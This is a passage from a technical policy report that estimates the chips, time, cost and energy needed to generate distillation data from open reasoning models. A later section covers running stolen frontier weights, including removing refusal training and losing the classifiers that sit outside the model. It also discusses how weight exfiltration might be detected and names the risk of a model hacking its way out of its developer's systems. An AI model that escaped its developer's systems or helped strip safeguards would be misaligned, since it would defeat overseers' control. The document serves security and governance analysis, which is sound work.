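A smaller model can need more cache memory per token. QwQ-32B, which has a more conventional design with 64 layers and eight sets of keys and values per layer, needs about 262 kilobytes per token, nearly four times as much as R1. On one H100, its 16-bit weights and the working space leave about 7 GB for the cache, enough for one 16,000-token answer. With 8-bit weights, the chip has room for nine. The weights of gpt-oss-120B take up about as much memory as QwQ-32B's 16-bit weights, but half of its layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, so its cache needs roughly 37 kilobytes per token and the same chip can hold about twelve answers of that length.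 Someone distilling from a small teacher would still want several chips.

### The cheapest machines that run it

A mixture-of-experts model can run on modest hardware. In most layers, R1 has 256 expert blocks and uses only eight of them per token, plus one more that is always active. Inference software can keep the attention parameters on a single graphics card and the expert blocks in the server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper and slower than the card's. The server's CPUs then do the experts' arithmetic.

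KTransformers, open-source software from a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, works this way. In 2025 its developers ran a four-bit R1 on a server with two 32-core processors and one gaming card with 24 GB of memory. The model took up 14 GB on the card and 382 GB of ordinary memory. It generated 11.3 tokens per second, compared with 4.5 for llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. It processed prompts at 74 tokens per second, and a later version of KTransformers reached 255.

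Some desktop computers can also hold R1, such as the version of Apple's 2025 Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory shared between its processor and graphics cores. The reviewer Dave Lee measured 17 to 18 tokens per second for four-bit R1 on this machine. That is about half the theoretical limit, since the chip can read 819 GB per second and each token requires reading about 21 GB of parameters.

These speeds are fine for one person asking questions, but too slow for the standard job of 8 billion tokens. The server would take about 22 years at 11.3 tokens per second, and the Mac would take over 14. Finishing in two months would require almost 90 Macs. For a set of 1,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each, the server would need ten days and the Mac a week. A hobbyist could therefore generate the small sets that worked well in early 2025, provided that most of the answers are usable.

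Running several answers at once helps these machines only a little. With an ordinary model, the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for every answer in progress, but in R1, different answers usually need different experts. If the choices are random, eight answers together use about 22% of the experts in a layer, seven times as many as one answer uses, so the machine gains almost nothing by running them together. With 64 answers the gain is a little over twofold, and with 256 it is about eightfold. Full nodes have enough memory and speed to run hundreds of answers together, but on a desktop the prompts and the arithmetic become a bottleneck long before that.

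Stronger quantization makes R1 smaller still. In January 2025 Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, released a version that averages 1.58 bits per parameter and needs 131 GB. Quantizing every layer to that level made the model repeat itself endlessly, so Unsloth kept the sensitive layers at higher precision. Unsloth reported a total throughput of about 140 tokens per second on two H100s. At that rate the standard job would take almost two years, and the teacher would be noticeably worse.

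For a distiller with two H100s, gpt-oss-120B is a much more sensible choice because it fits without further quantization and uses only about a seventh as many active parameters per token. It also fits on a desktop with 128 GB of memory. The cheapest practical set-up for generating a large reasoning dataset is therefore a small teacher on good chips, since running a famous model on poor hardware mostly demonstrates that it can run.

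### The same sum for Kimi K3

K3's published dimensions allow a fairly exact estimate of its expert parameters. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 92 of which are mixture-of-experts layers with 896 selectable experts each. Each expert consists of three 3,584 by 3,072 matrices, or 33 million parameters, so the selectable experts total 2.72 trillion parameters. Only 16 experts per layer are active at a time, which accounts for 49 billion of the model's 104 billion active parameters. The other 55 billion are always in use.

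Moonshot stores the selectable experts at four bits, with a shared eight-bit scaling number for every 32 parameters, so they take 4.25 bits per parameter, or about 1,446 GB. Moonshot left the remaining parameters unquantized at 16 bits, which adds 111 GB and brings the total to about 1,560 GB.

K3 fits on eight B300s, sixteen H200s or twenty-four H100s, but not on eight H200s or eight B200s. Its memory figure already includes the saving from four-bit storage, which shrinks R1 by about 40%. Moonshot trained K3 with the four-bit format from the start of post-training, so the published model avoids the loss that comes from quantizing a finished model. Fitting K3 on a smaller machine would require storing it at three bits or fewer.

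The cache is less of a problem. Only 24 of K3's layers store a record of every token, in the same compressed form as R1's. Together they need about 28 kilobytes per token, well under half of R1's figure. The other 69 layers keep a running summary of fixed size, which takes up roughly 0.4 GB per answer at 32-bit precision. A 16,000-token answer therefore needs about 0.9 GB, and an 80,000-token agent trajectory needs about 2.6 GB, less than half of what it would need on R1.

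A single node of eight B300s has 333 GB left after K3's weights and working space. That is enough to generate about 80 answers at once if each chip keeps a full copy of the compressed record, and up to 380 if the software divides the records evenly among the chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but for serving the model efficiently, including conversations of up to a million tokens. A distiller with shorter texts and no customers waiting can use far fewer.

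Keeping the experts in system memory would take a server with about 1.5 terabytes of RAM, plus graphics cards with well over 111 GB of memory in total. For each token, the CPUs would read about twice as much data as they do for four-bit R1. At half of R1's measured speed, the standard job would take more than 40 years.

No cluster within the draft treaty's exemption (16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 GB of memory) could hold the published form of K3 in its chips' memory. A node of eight B200s or B300s exceeds both limits. Eight H200s are exempt, since they count as about eight H100-equivalents and have 1,128 GB. They can hold V4-Pro with about 125 GB left for the cache.

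## From throughput to GPU-hours, cost and energy

Dividing the job's arithmetic by a chip's peak speed greatly underestimates the GPU-hours needed. The standard job of 8 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP with R1, which an H100 at its peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second would finish in about 170 hours. DeepSeek reports 5,000 GPU-hours for its own dataset, and Hugging Face's generation rate implies 32,000. A realistic estimate has to start from throughput, the number of tokens a chip or node produces per second, which depends mostly on how well the chips use their memory.

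### Why one answer at a time is so slow

To write a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. The speed at which they can do this is called memory bandwidth. A node of eight H200s can read 38.4 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. R1's active parameters take up 37 GB at eight bits, so a single answer can grow by at most

38,400 GB per second ÷ 37 GB ≈ 1,040 tokens per second.

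Real nodes run far below this limit. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM*, a guide to reproducing the company's benchmark results, reports 158 tokens per second for one answer on eight H200s. That figure includes the speedup from having the model guess several tokens ahead and then check them together. SemiAnalysis attributes such gaps to the delay in starting and synchronizing the many small programs that make up each step. At 158 tokens per second, the node uses less than a thousandth of its peak arithmetic capacity.

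Batching remedies this by generating many answers at once, so that they share each reading of the parameters. With 1,024 answers in progress, the same H200 node produces 11,489 tokens per second, 73 times as many as with one answer. Each answer grows much more slowly, at about 11 tokens per second.

With so many answers in progress, almost every expert block is used at every step, so the node reads the whole 671 GB. Each step now produces 1,024 tokens, so the node reads about 0.66 GB of weights per token instead of 37 GB. KV cache reads can't be shared in this way, because each answer has its own cache. In this test the prompts had 1,000 tokens and the answers 2,000, so an answer in progress had an average of about 2,000 tokens in its cache, or 0.14 GB. All the caches together add about 150 GB per step. Reading the weights and caches takes about 21 milliseconds per step, which would allow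 48,000 tokens per second. The measured throughput is a quarter of that, presumably because prefill, arithmetic and moving data between chips take up the rest of the time.

Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. In the time an H200 takes to read one eight-bit parameter, it can do about 412 operations, enough to use that parameter for 206 tokens. But each of R1's experts handles only one in 32 tokens on average. The node would therefore need about 6,600 answers in progress before arithmetic became the main limit instead of reading the experts, and it doesn't have enough memory for that many. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that larger batches and their larger caches push operators towards using several nodes.

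### Nobody is waiting for the answers

A company serving customers has to compromise on batch size, because a bigger batch increases each chip's total output but makes every customer wait longer. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed of each answer from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own service ran at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user in early 2025.

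A distiller can use the cheapest setting, even though it generates each answer most slowly, because no customer is waiting. On eight B200s with a four-bit R1, NVIDIA generated 35,612 tokens per second in total when running 3,072 answers at once, compared with 274 when running one. Each of the 3,072 answers grew by fewer than 12 tokens per second, so a 10,000-token trace would take about 14 minutes.

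The standard job would not quite reach these batch sizes, because its answers are longer and need more cache. At its mix of lengths, the B200 node can hold about 2,000 answers in progress and the H200 node about 700. NVIDIA's figures therefore slightly overstate performance on long reasoning.

Older chips also remain useful for generating data because the work can tolerate delay. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's GB200 racks, which link 72 Blackwell chips, produced up to 55 times as much per chip as H100s when each user received 75 tokens per second. The gap is far smaller when each user receives tokens more slowly. There, Nvidia's B200 node produced only 3.1 times as much as its H200 node, and part of that gain came from using four-bit parameters. An inspector should therefore consider a room of H100s or H200s a possible site for generating data.

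### Spreading the work over many chips

Large operators get bigger batches through expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips. Each chip holds 32 of a layer's 256 experts when the model is spread over eight chips, but only four when it is spread over 64. With 64 chips, each one has less to read at every step and more memory left for the cache, and its experts receive tokens from every answer in the cluster. The drawback is heavy traffic between the chips, because each token has to travel to its experts and back in nearly every layer.

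Many operators also use separate machines for prefill and decode. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, while decode needs memory bandwidth, and a long prompt on a shared machine can delay answers already in progress. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025) describes such a system on 96 H100s, built with SGLang, free serving software. With 2,000-token prompts, each node processed 52,300 prompt tokens or generated 22,300 answer tokens per second. LMSYS says this nearly matched DeepSeek's own throughput.

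Separate machines would help little with the standard job, because its prompts are only around a hundred tokens long, but they matter much more for agents.

### What the benchmarks count

InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, gives the most widely available figures. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* lists a peak of 1,376 tokens per second per chip, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* lists 2,965, and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* lists 13,430. These totals include both prompts and answers. The test uses prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, so only about a ninth of the tokens are output.

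If all of the 13,430 were output, eight B200s could finish the standard job in 21 hours. Counting only the ninth that was output gives almost eight days, but this overestimates the time because the chips in the test also had to process long prompts, which the standard job doesn't have. For set-ups with separate prefill and decode machines, InferenceX also divides throughput by the number of prefill or decode chips instead of the total. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H200* warns that this makes direct comparisons with other set-ups unreliable.

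The offline test in MLPerf, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, is closer to data generation. The system can process questions in large batches with no time limit on each one, and the quantized model must keep 99% of the original's accuracy. Nvidia announced in 2025 that a system with eight Blackwell chips could exceed 30,000 tokens per second on R1. *AI Inference*, a table of MLPerf results, lists 33,379 for eight B200s, which supports that claim.

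Newer systems are much faster. In April 2026, NVIDIA reported 9,821 tokens per second per chip on a rack of 72 GB300s, up from 5,842 on the same hardware six months earlier. Four such racks together produced almost 2.5 million tokens per second, enough to generate the standard job's 8 billion tokens in under an hour.

HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that in the latest MLPerf round, published in September 2026, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips had the highest total throughput on R1, and a 72-chip system of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation was 95% faster than the GB300. AMD's chips are also competitive per chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* gives the MI355X two thirds of the GB200's throughput at a fairly high speed per user, so counting only Nvidia chips could miss a capable site.

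Throughput in real services tends to be lower, because demand varies and customers want quick replies. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces the figures DeepSeek published for 24 hours in February 2025. An average of 226.75 nodes, with eight H800s each, processed 608 billion prompt tokens and generated 168 billion answer tokens. The cache already held 56% of the prompt tokens. Dividing the output by all the chips, including those doing prefill, gives about 1,070 tokens per second per chip. The average answer had 4,989 tokens in the cache, close enough to the 5,600 expected in the standard job for a fair comparison.

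The cloud company CoreWeave reported a higher figure in July 2026 from MLPerf's newer Endpoints test, which sends requests to a running service. CoreWeave used 68 GB200s to handle 16,384 requests at once.

| Measurement of R1 | Chip | Tokens counted | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceX peak | H100 | prompt and answer | 1,376 |
| InferenceX peak | H200 | prompt and answer | 2,965 |
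| InferenceX peak | B200 | prompt and answer | 13,430 |
| DeepSeek's service, 2025 | H800 | answer | 1,070 |
| NVIDIA's guide, one node | H200 | answer | 1,436 |
| NVIDIA's guide, one node | B200 | answer | 4,451 |
| MLPerf offline, one node, 2025 | B200 | answer | 4,172 |
| CoreWeave, MLPerf Endpoints, 2026 | GB200 | answer | 6,496 |
| MLPerf offline, one rack, 2026 | GB300 | answer | 9,821 |

In NVIDIA's test, a single H200 node had higher throughput per chip than DeepSeek's entire service. Running R1 efficiently therefore doesn't require hundreds of nodes, at least when prompts are short and there are no customers to serve.

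### Two datasets, six times apart

Both of the reported jobs produced about 800,000 examples. *DeepSeek-R1* gives 5,000 H800 GPU-hours for creating the fine-tuning data. Hugging Face made 25 traces per H100-hour, so 800,000 traces took about

800,000 ÷ 25 = 32,000 GPU-hours,

or 2.6 days on its 512 chips. The H800 and the H100 do arithmetic at the same speed, so the chips don't explain the gap.

The two sets of 800,000 also count different things, because Hugging Face's includes wrong answers and DeepSeek's leaves them out. Tokens give a better comparison. With no more than 10,000 tokens per trace, Hugging Face generated at most 69 tokens per second on each GPU. DeepSeek's finished set has 4.3 billion tokens, so even if it discarded nothing, it generated at least 240 per second on each GPU, 3.4 times as many. At the rate of DeepSeek's public service, the 5,000 GPU-hours would have produced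 about 19 billion tokens, or four to five for every one DeepSeek kept. That ratio is plausible for rejection sampling, although DeepSeek does not say whether the 5,000 GPU-hours include running the V3 model that judged some of the answers.

Much of Hugging Face's disadvantage came from its software. It ran the job only weeks after R1's release, when free serving software handled the model poorly. It first used vLLM, which generated 15 traces per H100-hour, then switched to SGLang, which generated 25 on the same chips. With vLLM alone, the job would have taken over 53,000 GPU-hours.

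Memory was the other problem. R1 at eight bits needs two H100 nodes, but one of the project's members said in a reply to a reader that they had spread it over four to keep the cache from filling up. The chips then had to exchange data over the network between nodes. DeepSeek had designed its serving system around this model and could spread the experts more efficiently. Hugging Face did not measure these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But LMSYS's result three months later shows that H100s could do far better with free software.

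### The standard job on one node

Dividing GPU-hours by 192 gives the number of days the job would take on one eight-chip node. DeepSeek's total comes to 26 days and Hugging Face's to 167. At Nvidia's round figure of 30,000 tokens per second for eight Blackwell chips, 8 billion tokens take about 3 days.

Multiplying these GPU-hours by a rental price gives their cost. InferenceX's price survey from July 2026 puts retail rental at $1.78 per hour for an H100, $2.05 for an H200 and $2.60 for a B200. Large cloud companies that own their chips pay about a third less. Other surveys find much higher prices. For example, Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200 Inference Evaluation* (2026) calculated an average of $7.80 for a B200 and $4.71 for an MI355X, so the rental price of a B200 can vary by a factor of three.

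SemiAnalysis gives throughput both per chip and per megawatt, and the ratio of the two implies a power draw of about 1.4 kilowatts per H200 and 1.7 per B200. These figures are roughly twice what the H200 chip itself draws, so they evidently include a share of the rest of the server's power. The table also uses the H200's power figure for the H100 and H800, and the H100's price for the H800.

| Rate taken from | Chips | Days on one node | GPU-hours | Rental cost | Energy (MWh) |
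|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, early 2025 | H100 | 167 | 32,000 | $57,000 | 44 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, fine-tuning data | H800 | 26 | 5,000 | $8,900 | 7 |
| DeepSeek's service | H800 | 11 | 2,070 | $3,700 | 3 |
| NVIDIA's guide | H200 | 8 | 1,550 | $3,200 | 2 |
| Nvidia's Blackwell maximum | B200 | 3 | 590 | $1,500 | 1 |

The first three rows are hypothetical because they come from clusters, and a single H100 or H800 node cannot hold R1 at eight bits. The H200 and B200 rows come from single-node tests and could be reproduced almost exactly, except for slightly smaller batches. At Signal65's price, the B200 job would cost about $4,600.

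For a small company or university department with access to a node, neither cost nor energy is much of an obstacle, even in the slowest case. That case uses 44 megawatt-hours, about what four American homes use in a year, and the electricity would cost $4,400 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. In the fastest case, the electricity would cost about $100.

### The assumption that matters most

How well the operator's software uses the chips affects the estimate most. DeepSeek's service generated about 15 times as many tokens per second per chip as Hugging Face did, on chips with the same arithmetic speed. Moving from an H200 node to a B200 node changes the estimate by a factor of three, as does the choice between the two B200 prices.

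The amount of text matters almost as much, since it can range from a tenth of the standard job to several times its size. A smaller teacher also helps. gpt-oss-120B needs about a seventh of R1's arithmetic for the same number of tokens, but the saving in machine time would probably be different because memory limits the speed.

An inspector can identify the chips but often cannot tell how well the software runs. In late 2026 it is safer to assume that it runs well, because the efficient programs are free and NVIDIA publishes the exact commands for its results. Hugging Face's rate dates from before most of the improvements, so using it today would put a competent distiller's speed many times too low. The estimates also need regular updating, since software alone raised the GB300's MLPerf result by 68% in six months.

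Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to which chips can do the work. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market under American export rules, has only 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that China's Ant Group got 5,700 output tokens per second from each node of eight H20s, with prompts of 4,096 tokens. That is a quarter of what LMSYS got from an H100 node with shorter prompts. At Ant Group's rate, the standard job would take 16 node-days.

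This is a problem for limits that count computing power. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore exempt a cluster of 106 H20s, which could finish the standard job in little more than a day. Its separate memory limit of 1,280 GB works much better, because 14 H20s with 96 GB each exceed it.

### The same estimate for agents

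Agent trajectories change the balance between prefill and decode. For 200,000 coding trajectories of 80,000 tokens each, the teacher generates 4 billion tokens and processes at least 12 billion input tokens.

The longer conversations slow down token generation. The average trajectory in progress has about 40,000 tokens in R1's cache, which take up 2.8 GB. An H200 node can hold about 95 such trajectories at once, compared with 700 answers in the standard job. At each step, the node still has to read almost all of the expert weights, plus 267 GB of cache, but it produces only 95 tokens. This lowers the memory-bandwidth limit to about 4,000 tokens per second. Generating 4 billion tokens would take 12 days at that limit, or 46 days if the node reached only a quarter of it, as in NVIDIA's test.

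The time needed to read prompts depends on caching. LMSYS's figure of 52,300 prompt tokens per second per node is for short prompts. When each new token has to be compared with 40,000 earlier ones, attention raises the work per token to about three and a half times as much, so the 12 billion tokens would take around 9 days if the server never had to read anything twice. Without caching, it would have to read 400 billion tokens, which would take about 230 days by the same calculation.

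Real coding agents reuse most, but not all, of their text. SemiAnalysis built its AgentX benchmark from 393 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* reports that the median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. An illustrative session in *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* takes 92.6% of its input from the cache. At its last request, the server reuses 234,900 tokens, reads 1,600 new ones and writes 390. At that 92.6% hit rate, R1 would have to read about 30 billion tokens for the agent job, which would take roughly three weeks.

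The agent job would therefore take one H200 node 3 to 10 weeks, cost about $8,000 to $27,000 in rent, and use 5 to 18 megawatt-hours. The standard job would take 8 days and cost $3,200. If the distiller wants 200,000 successful attempts and only 31% succeed, as in the set released by Ahmad and colleagues, the agent job's figures more than triple. At the top of the range, it would then take about seven months on one node and cost almost $90,000, not counting the ordinary servers that run the tools.

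Trajectories waiting for a test suite to finish could slow generation further, because they occupy cache memory without producing tokens. Operators can move the cache to ordinary memory or disk and reuse it later. SemiAnalysis treats this kind of reuse as central to agent performance, whereas tests with fixed prompts mostly reflect the chips themselves. An inspector assessing a site for agent work should therefore look at its ordinary memory and fast storage as well as its AI chips.

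Measurements on Kimi K3 show how much the newest hardware helps. NVIDIA (2026) reports results from the agent test now included in MLPerf Endpoints, in which the median conversation grows from about 30,000 tokens to about 200,000 after 300 responses. With each user getting at least 50 tokens per second, 48 GB300s handled 48 requests at once and produced 2,210 tokens per second, using 60 kilowatts. At the same minimum speed, 32 Vera Rubin chips handled 1,024 requests at once and produced 41,414 tokens per second, using 101 kilowatts.

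At these rates, writing the agent job's 4 billion tokens would take 21 days and 30 megawatt-hours on the GB300s, but 27 hours and under 3 megawatt-hours on the Vera Rubin chips. Both systems were set up to respond quickly to each user, and the GB300s were handling just one request per chip, so a distiller who can accept slower responses could probably get much higher throughput.

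## Running stolen weights, and how a theft might be noticed

The hardware estimates for R1 and Kimi K3 use dimensions that their developers published. An analyst outside the company has to guess the dimensions of a stolen model, so its hardware estimate is a range.

### What a thief would gain

The best closed models are roughly four to ten months ahead of the best open ones, so a stolen teacher would give a distiller a head start of about that length. The advantage is temporary because open models will catch up with the stolen copy, which does not improve.

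Whoever holds the weights can also record everything the model writes, including reasoning that a commercial API may hide or summarise, as well as the probability of every possible next token. No provider can see the prompts or cut off access.

Most of the safeguards would disappear too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of its released models and block prohibited cyber activity. These run alongside the model, so a thief with only the weights wouldn't have them. The model's tendency to refuse is part of the weights, but the thief could remove much of it with further training. Losing these safeguards matters far more when the student is meant to learn hacking or biology than when it is trained on mathematics traces, which a model seldom refuses to write.

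Someone who has stolen a frontier model may not want to distil it, since they can use it directly. Distillation is useful if the thief wants a model that is cheap to run, or one they can distribute widely without releasing the stolen weights. The same machines could run the stolen model both for direct use and to generate distillation data, so generating data might take up only a small part of their time.

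### How big the closed models are

Developers almost always keep even the parameter count secret, as *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) points out. Elon Musk's xAI is the main exception. Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. A later model isn't always bigger, since the newer Grok 4.5 uses a base model of only 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) that Musk said in April that xAI was training models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters. Grok 5 had not come out by early December.

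For other companies, analysts have to infer the size. One method uses price and speed, since a bigger model costs more to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters, based on its speed of around 60 tokens per second and its price of $15 per million output tokens. The method's weakness is that outsiders don't know the company's profit margin or how efficient its software is.

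*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measures how much factual knowledge a model stores. A model can often work out the answer to a reasoning problem, but it has to store an obscure fact, such as the year a minor university opened, in its parameters. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models of known size. On that line, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the score by 15.9 percentage points.

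| Model | Li's estimate (trillions of parameters) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 1.1–11.2 |
| Grok-4 | 2.0 | 0.6–6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.5–5.1 |

Musk's statement implies that Grok 4 has about 3 trillion parameters, so Li's estimate is a third too low, though 3 trillion is well within its range. The ranges are wide because a five-point difference in the score doubles the estimated size. Refusals also distort the results. Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 0.24 trillion, a seventh of the estimate for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals.

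Scoring choices matter even more, and have moved the estimate for GPT-5.5 by a factor of six without any new information about the model. The first version of Li's paper put it at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the code for their post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. They found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They warn against believing that number either, and treat the change as evidence that the method is unreliable. Li has since stopped deducting points for wrong answers and removed 89 questions, which produced the current estimate of 4.7 trillion.

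A third approach is to work out what model size the hardware makes economical. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argues that companies have little reason to keep their biggest models much smaller than the largest their racks can serve quickly. After also accounting for training compute, he estimates that a leading 2026 model would have about 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active. He is estimating what companies could sensibly build and has no inside information about any particular model.

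A reasonable working range for the closed models of 2026 is 1 to 5 trillion parameters. Ten trillion is a useful high case because it is Nesov's estimate and the size of one model xAI says it is training.

### One node or one rack

The table shows the smallest machine for each model size, using the same memory arithmetic as for open models. The calculation allows 0.55 GB per billion parameters at four bits, a tenth of the memory for working space, and at least 200 GB for the KV cache. Each node has eight chips. The last column uses Nesov's figure of about 14 terabytes of memory for a rack of 72 GB200 chips.

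| Parameters (trillions) | Precision | Weights (GB) | H200 nodes | B200 nodes | Share of one rack's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 bits | 550 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 | 8 bits | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 4 bits | 1,650 | 2 | 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 8 bits | 3,000 | 4 | 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 4 bits | 2,750 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 8 bits | 5,000 | 6 | 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 4 bits | 5,500 | 6 | 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 8 bits | 10,000 | 11 | 8 | 71% |

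One rack can hold the model in every case, so a thief who didn't know its size in advance could plan for a rack. With older or cheaper chips, the model would need between one and eleven nodes.

Limits on chip memory would cover most of these machines. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts clusters with up to 1,280 GB of memory. At four bits per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters could run within that limit, but the weights alone of a model with 3 trillion would exceed it.

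### GPU-hours for the standard job

Machine time depends mostly on the active parameters, which are even harder to estimate than the total. They make up about 3% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4% of Kimi K3 and 5.5% of R1, against 13% in Nesov's estimate. Taking R1 on B200s as the reference, at 590 GPU-hours for 8 billion tokens, the standard job needs roughly

GPU-hours ≈ 590 × (active parameters in billions ÷ 37).

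This assumes that the stolen model writes traces as long as R1's and runs on software as good as NVIDIA's for R1. The second assumption is optimistic for stolen weights. DeepSeek's service generated about 15 times as many tokens per chip as Hugging Face did with R1 in early 2025, so the last column uses that factor to estimate the effect of poor software.

| Parameters (trillions) | Active, at 3–13% (billions) | GPU-hours, good software | Days on one rack, good software | Days on one rack, poor software |
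|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–130 | 480–2,100 | 0.3–1.2 | 4–18 |
| 3 | 90–390 | 1,400–6,200 | 0.8–3.6 | 12–54 |
| 5 | 150–650 | 2,400–10,400 | 1.4–6 | 21–90 |
| 10 | 300–1,300 | 4,800–20,700 | 3–12 | 42–180 |

For a model with 1 to 5 trillion parameters, the job could take anywhere from 480 to about 156,000 GPU-hours. Within that range, poor software increases the time by a factor of 15, and differences in the number of active parameters change it by a factor of about 22.

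The planning case here is a model with 3 trillion parameters, 5% of them active, running on software a third as fast as the best. The standard job would need about 7,200 GPU-hours, or four days on one GB200 rack. It would use 14 megawatt-hours at the 140 kilowatts Nesov gives for such a rack, and rent would cost $19,000 at $2.60 per GPU-hour. Two B200 nodes could hold the same model at four bits but would need at least 19 days, probably more because fewer answers fit in the cache.

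Even the slowest case in the usual range, three months on one rack, is feasible for a state or a large company. A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to stop anyone able to steal a frontier model.

### What the weights file leaves out

A weights file is a collection of large tables of numbers. Their shapes reveal much about the model, such as the number of layers, but don't fully specify the calculation. For example, they don't show how many experts the model selects for each token. Software that gets such details wrong produces nonsense or, worse for the thief, slightly degraded text.

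The tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model was trained on, is usually stored separately from the weights. So is the template that marks where a question ends and an answer begins. Both files are small, but the model is useless without the tokenizer and unreliable without the template.

The main thing a thief would still lack is fast serving software. Musk said this month that xAI had spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training, reinforcement learning and inference, according to 凤凰网. A thief needs only the inference part, and it doesn't have to be reliable enough for millions of customers. R1 is a more direct comparison. Outsiders took about four months to nearly match DeepSeek's own throughput, but DeepSeek had published the architecture and working code, so a thief with only the weights would take longer.

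A model's parameters are just numbers, so they can run on any chip with enough memory, although the fastest programs for running them are each written for one type of chip. A company that served its model only on Google's or Amazon's chips would have little software that worked on Nvidia's. Anthropic, at least, also uses Nvidia chips. 凤凰网 reports that SpaceX's filings describe an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing from about 325,000 of them.

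No public case shows how long it would take to get stolen weights running. A skilled team would probably need days if the tokenizer and code came with the weights. Without them, it would probably need a few weeks to get correct output, assuming a fairly conventional design. Matching the developer's speed could take several more months, but slow software is good enough for generating a single dataset. Missing software would therefore delay a competent thief by weeks, which is short compared with closed models' lead of four to ten months.

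### How the owner might notice

The size of the file is the defender's main advantage. At four bits, a model of 3 trillion parameters takes up 1,650 GB, about a hundred times as much as the finished text of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. Copying it out would take 22 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, it would take 19 days, which leaves far more time to notice and stop the transfer.

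Low limits on outgoing data are practical because a language model's normal output is small. At the fastest speed NVIDIA has reported for R1, a rack of 72 chips generates about 700,000 tokens per second, which is only 3 megabytes of text per second. The owner sometimes has to move whole models between data centres, and someone must approve an exception for each transfer.

In a May 2025 report, Anthropic said its protections included limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions. The rule is aimed partly at insiders, because a single employee, or a criminal with that employee's password, can't complete such an action alone. By August 2026, Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. With fewer accounts, unusual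 logins are easier to spot in the access logs.

These controls now also have to guard against the models themselves. Besides the older risk of theft, Anthropic names the risk that its own models could hack their way out of its systems. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the safeguards against misaligned models.

An incident in 2026 shows that detection can be slow even at a company that takes security seriously. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without permission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company, which then contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and controls on weights are probably stricter than those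 on contractor accounts.

A theft is much harder to detect after the weights have been transferred, because any later evidence has to come from the thief's data centre, from informants or from the student model.

### How secure the laboratories are

The usual scale for weight security comes from the research organisation RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report argues that companies and governments need a shared way to describe how well a model is protected. A summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The report rates how feasible each one is for different kinds of attacker, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company should be able to withstand at each level.

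| Level | Attacker the company should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | organised cybercriminals and insiders |
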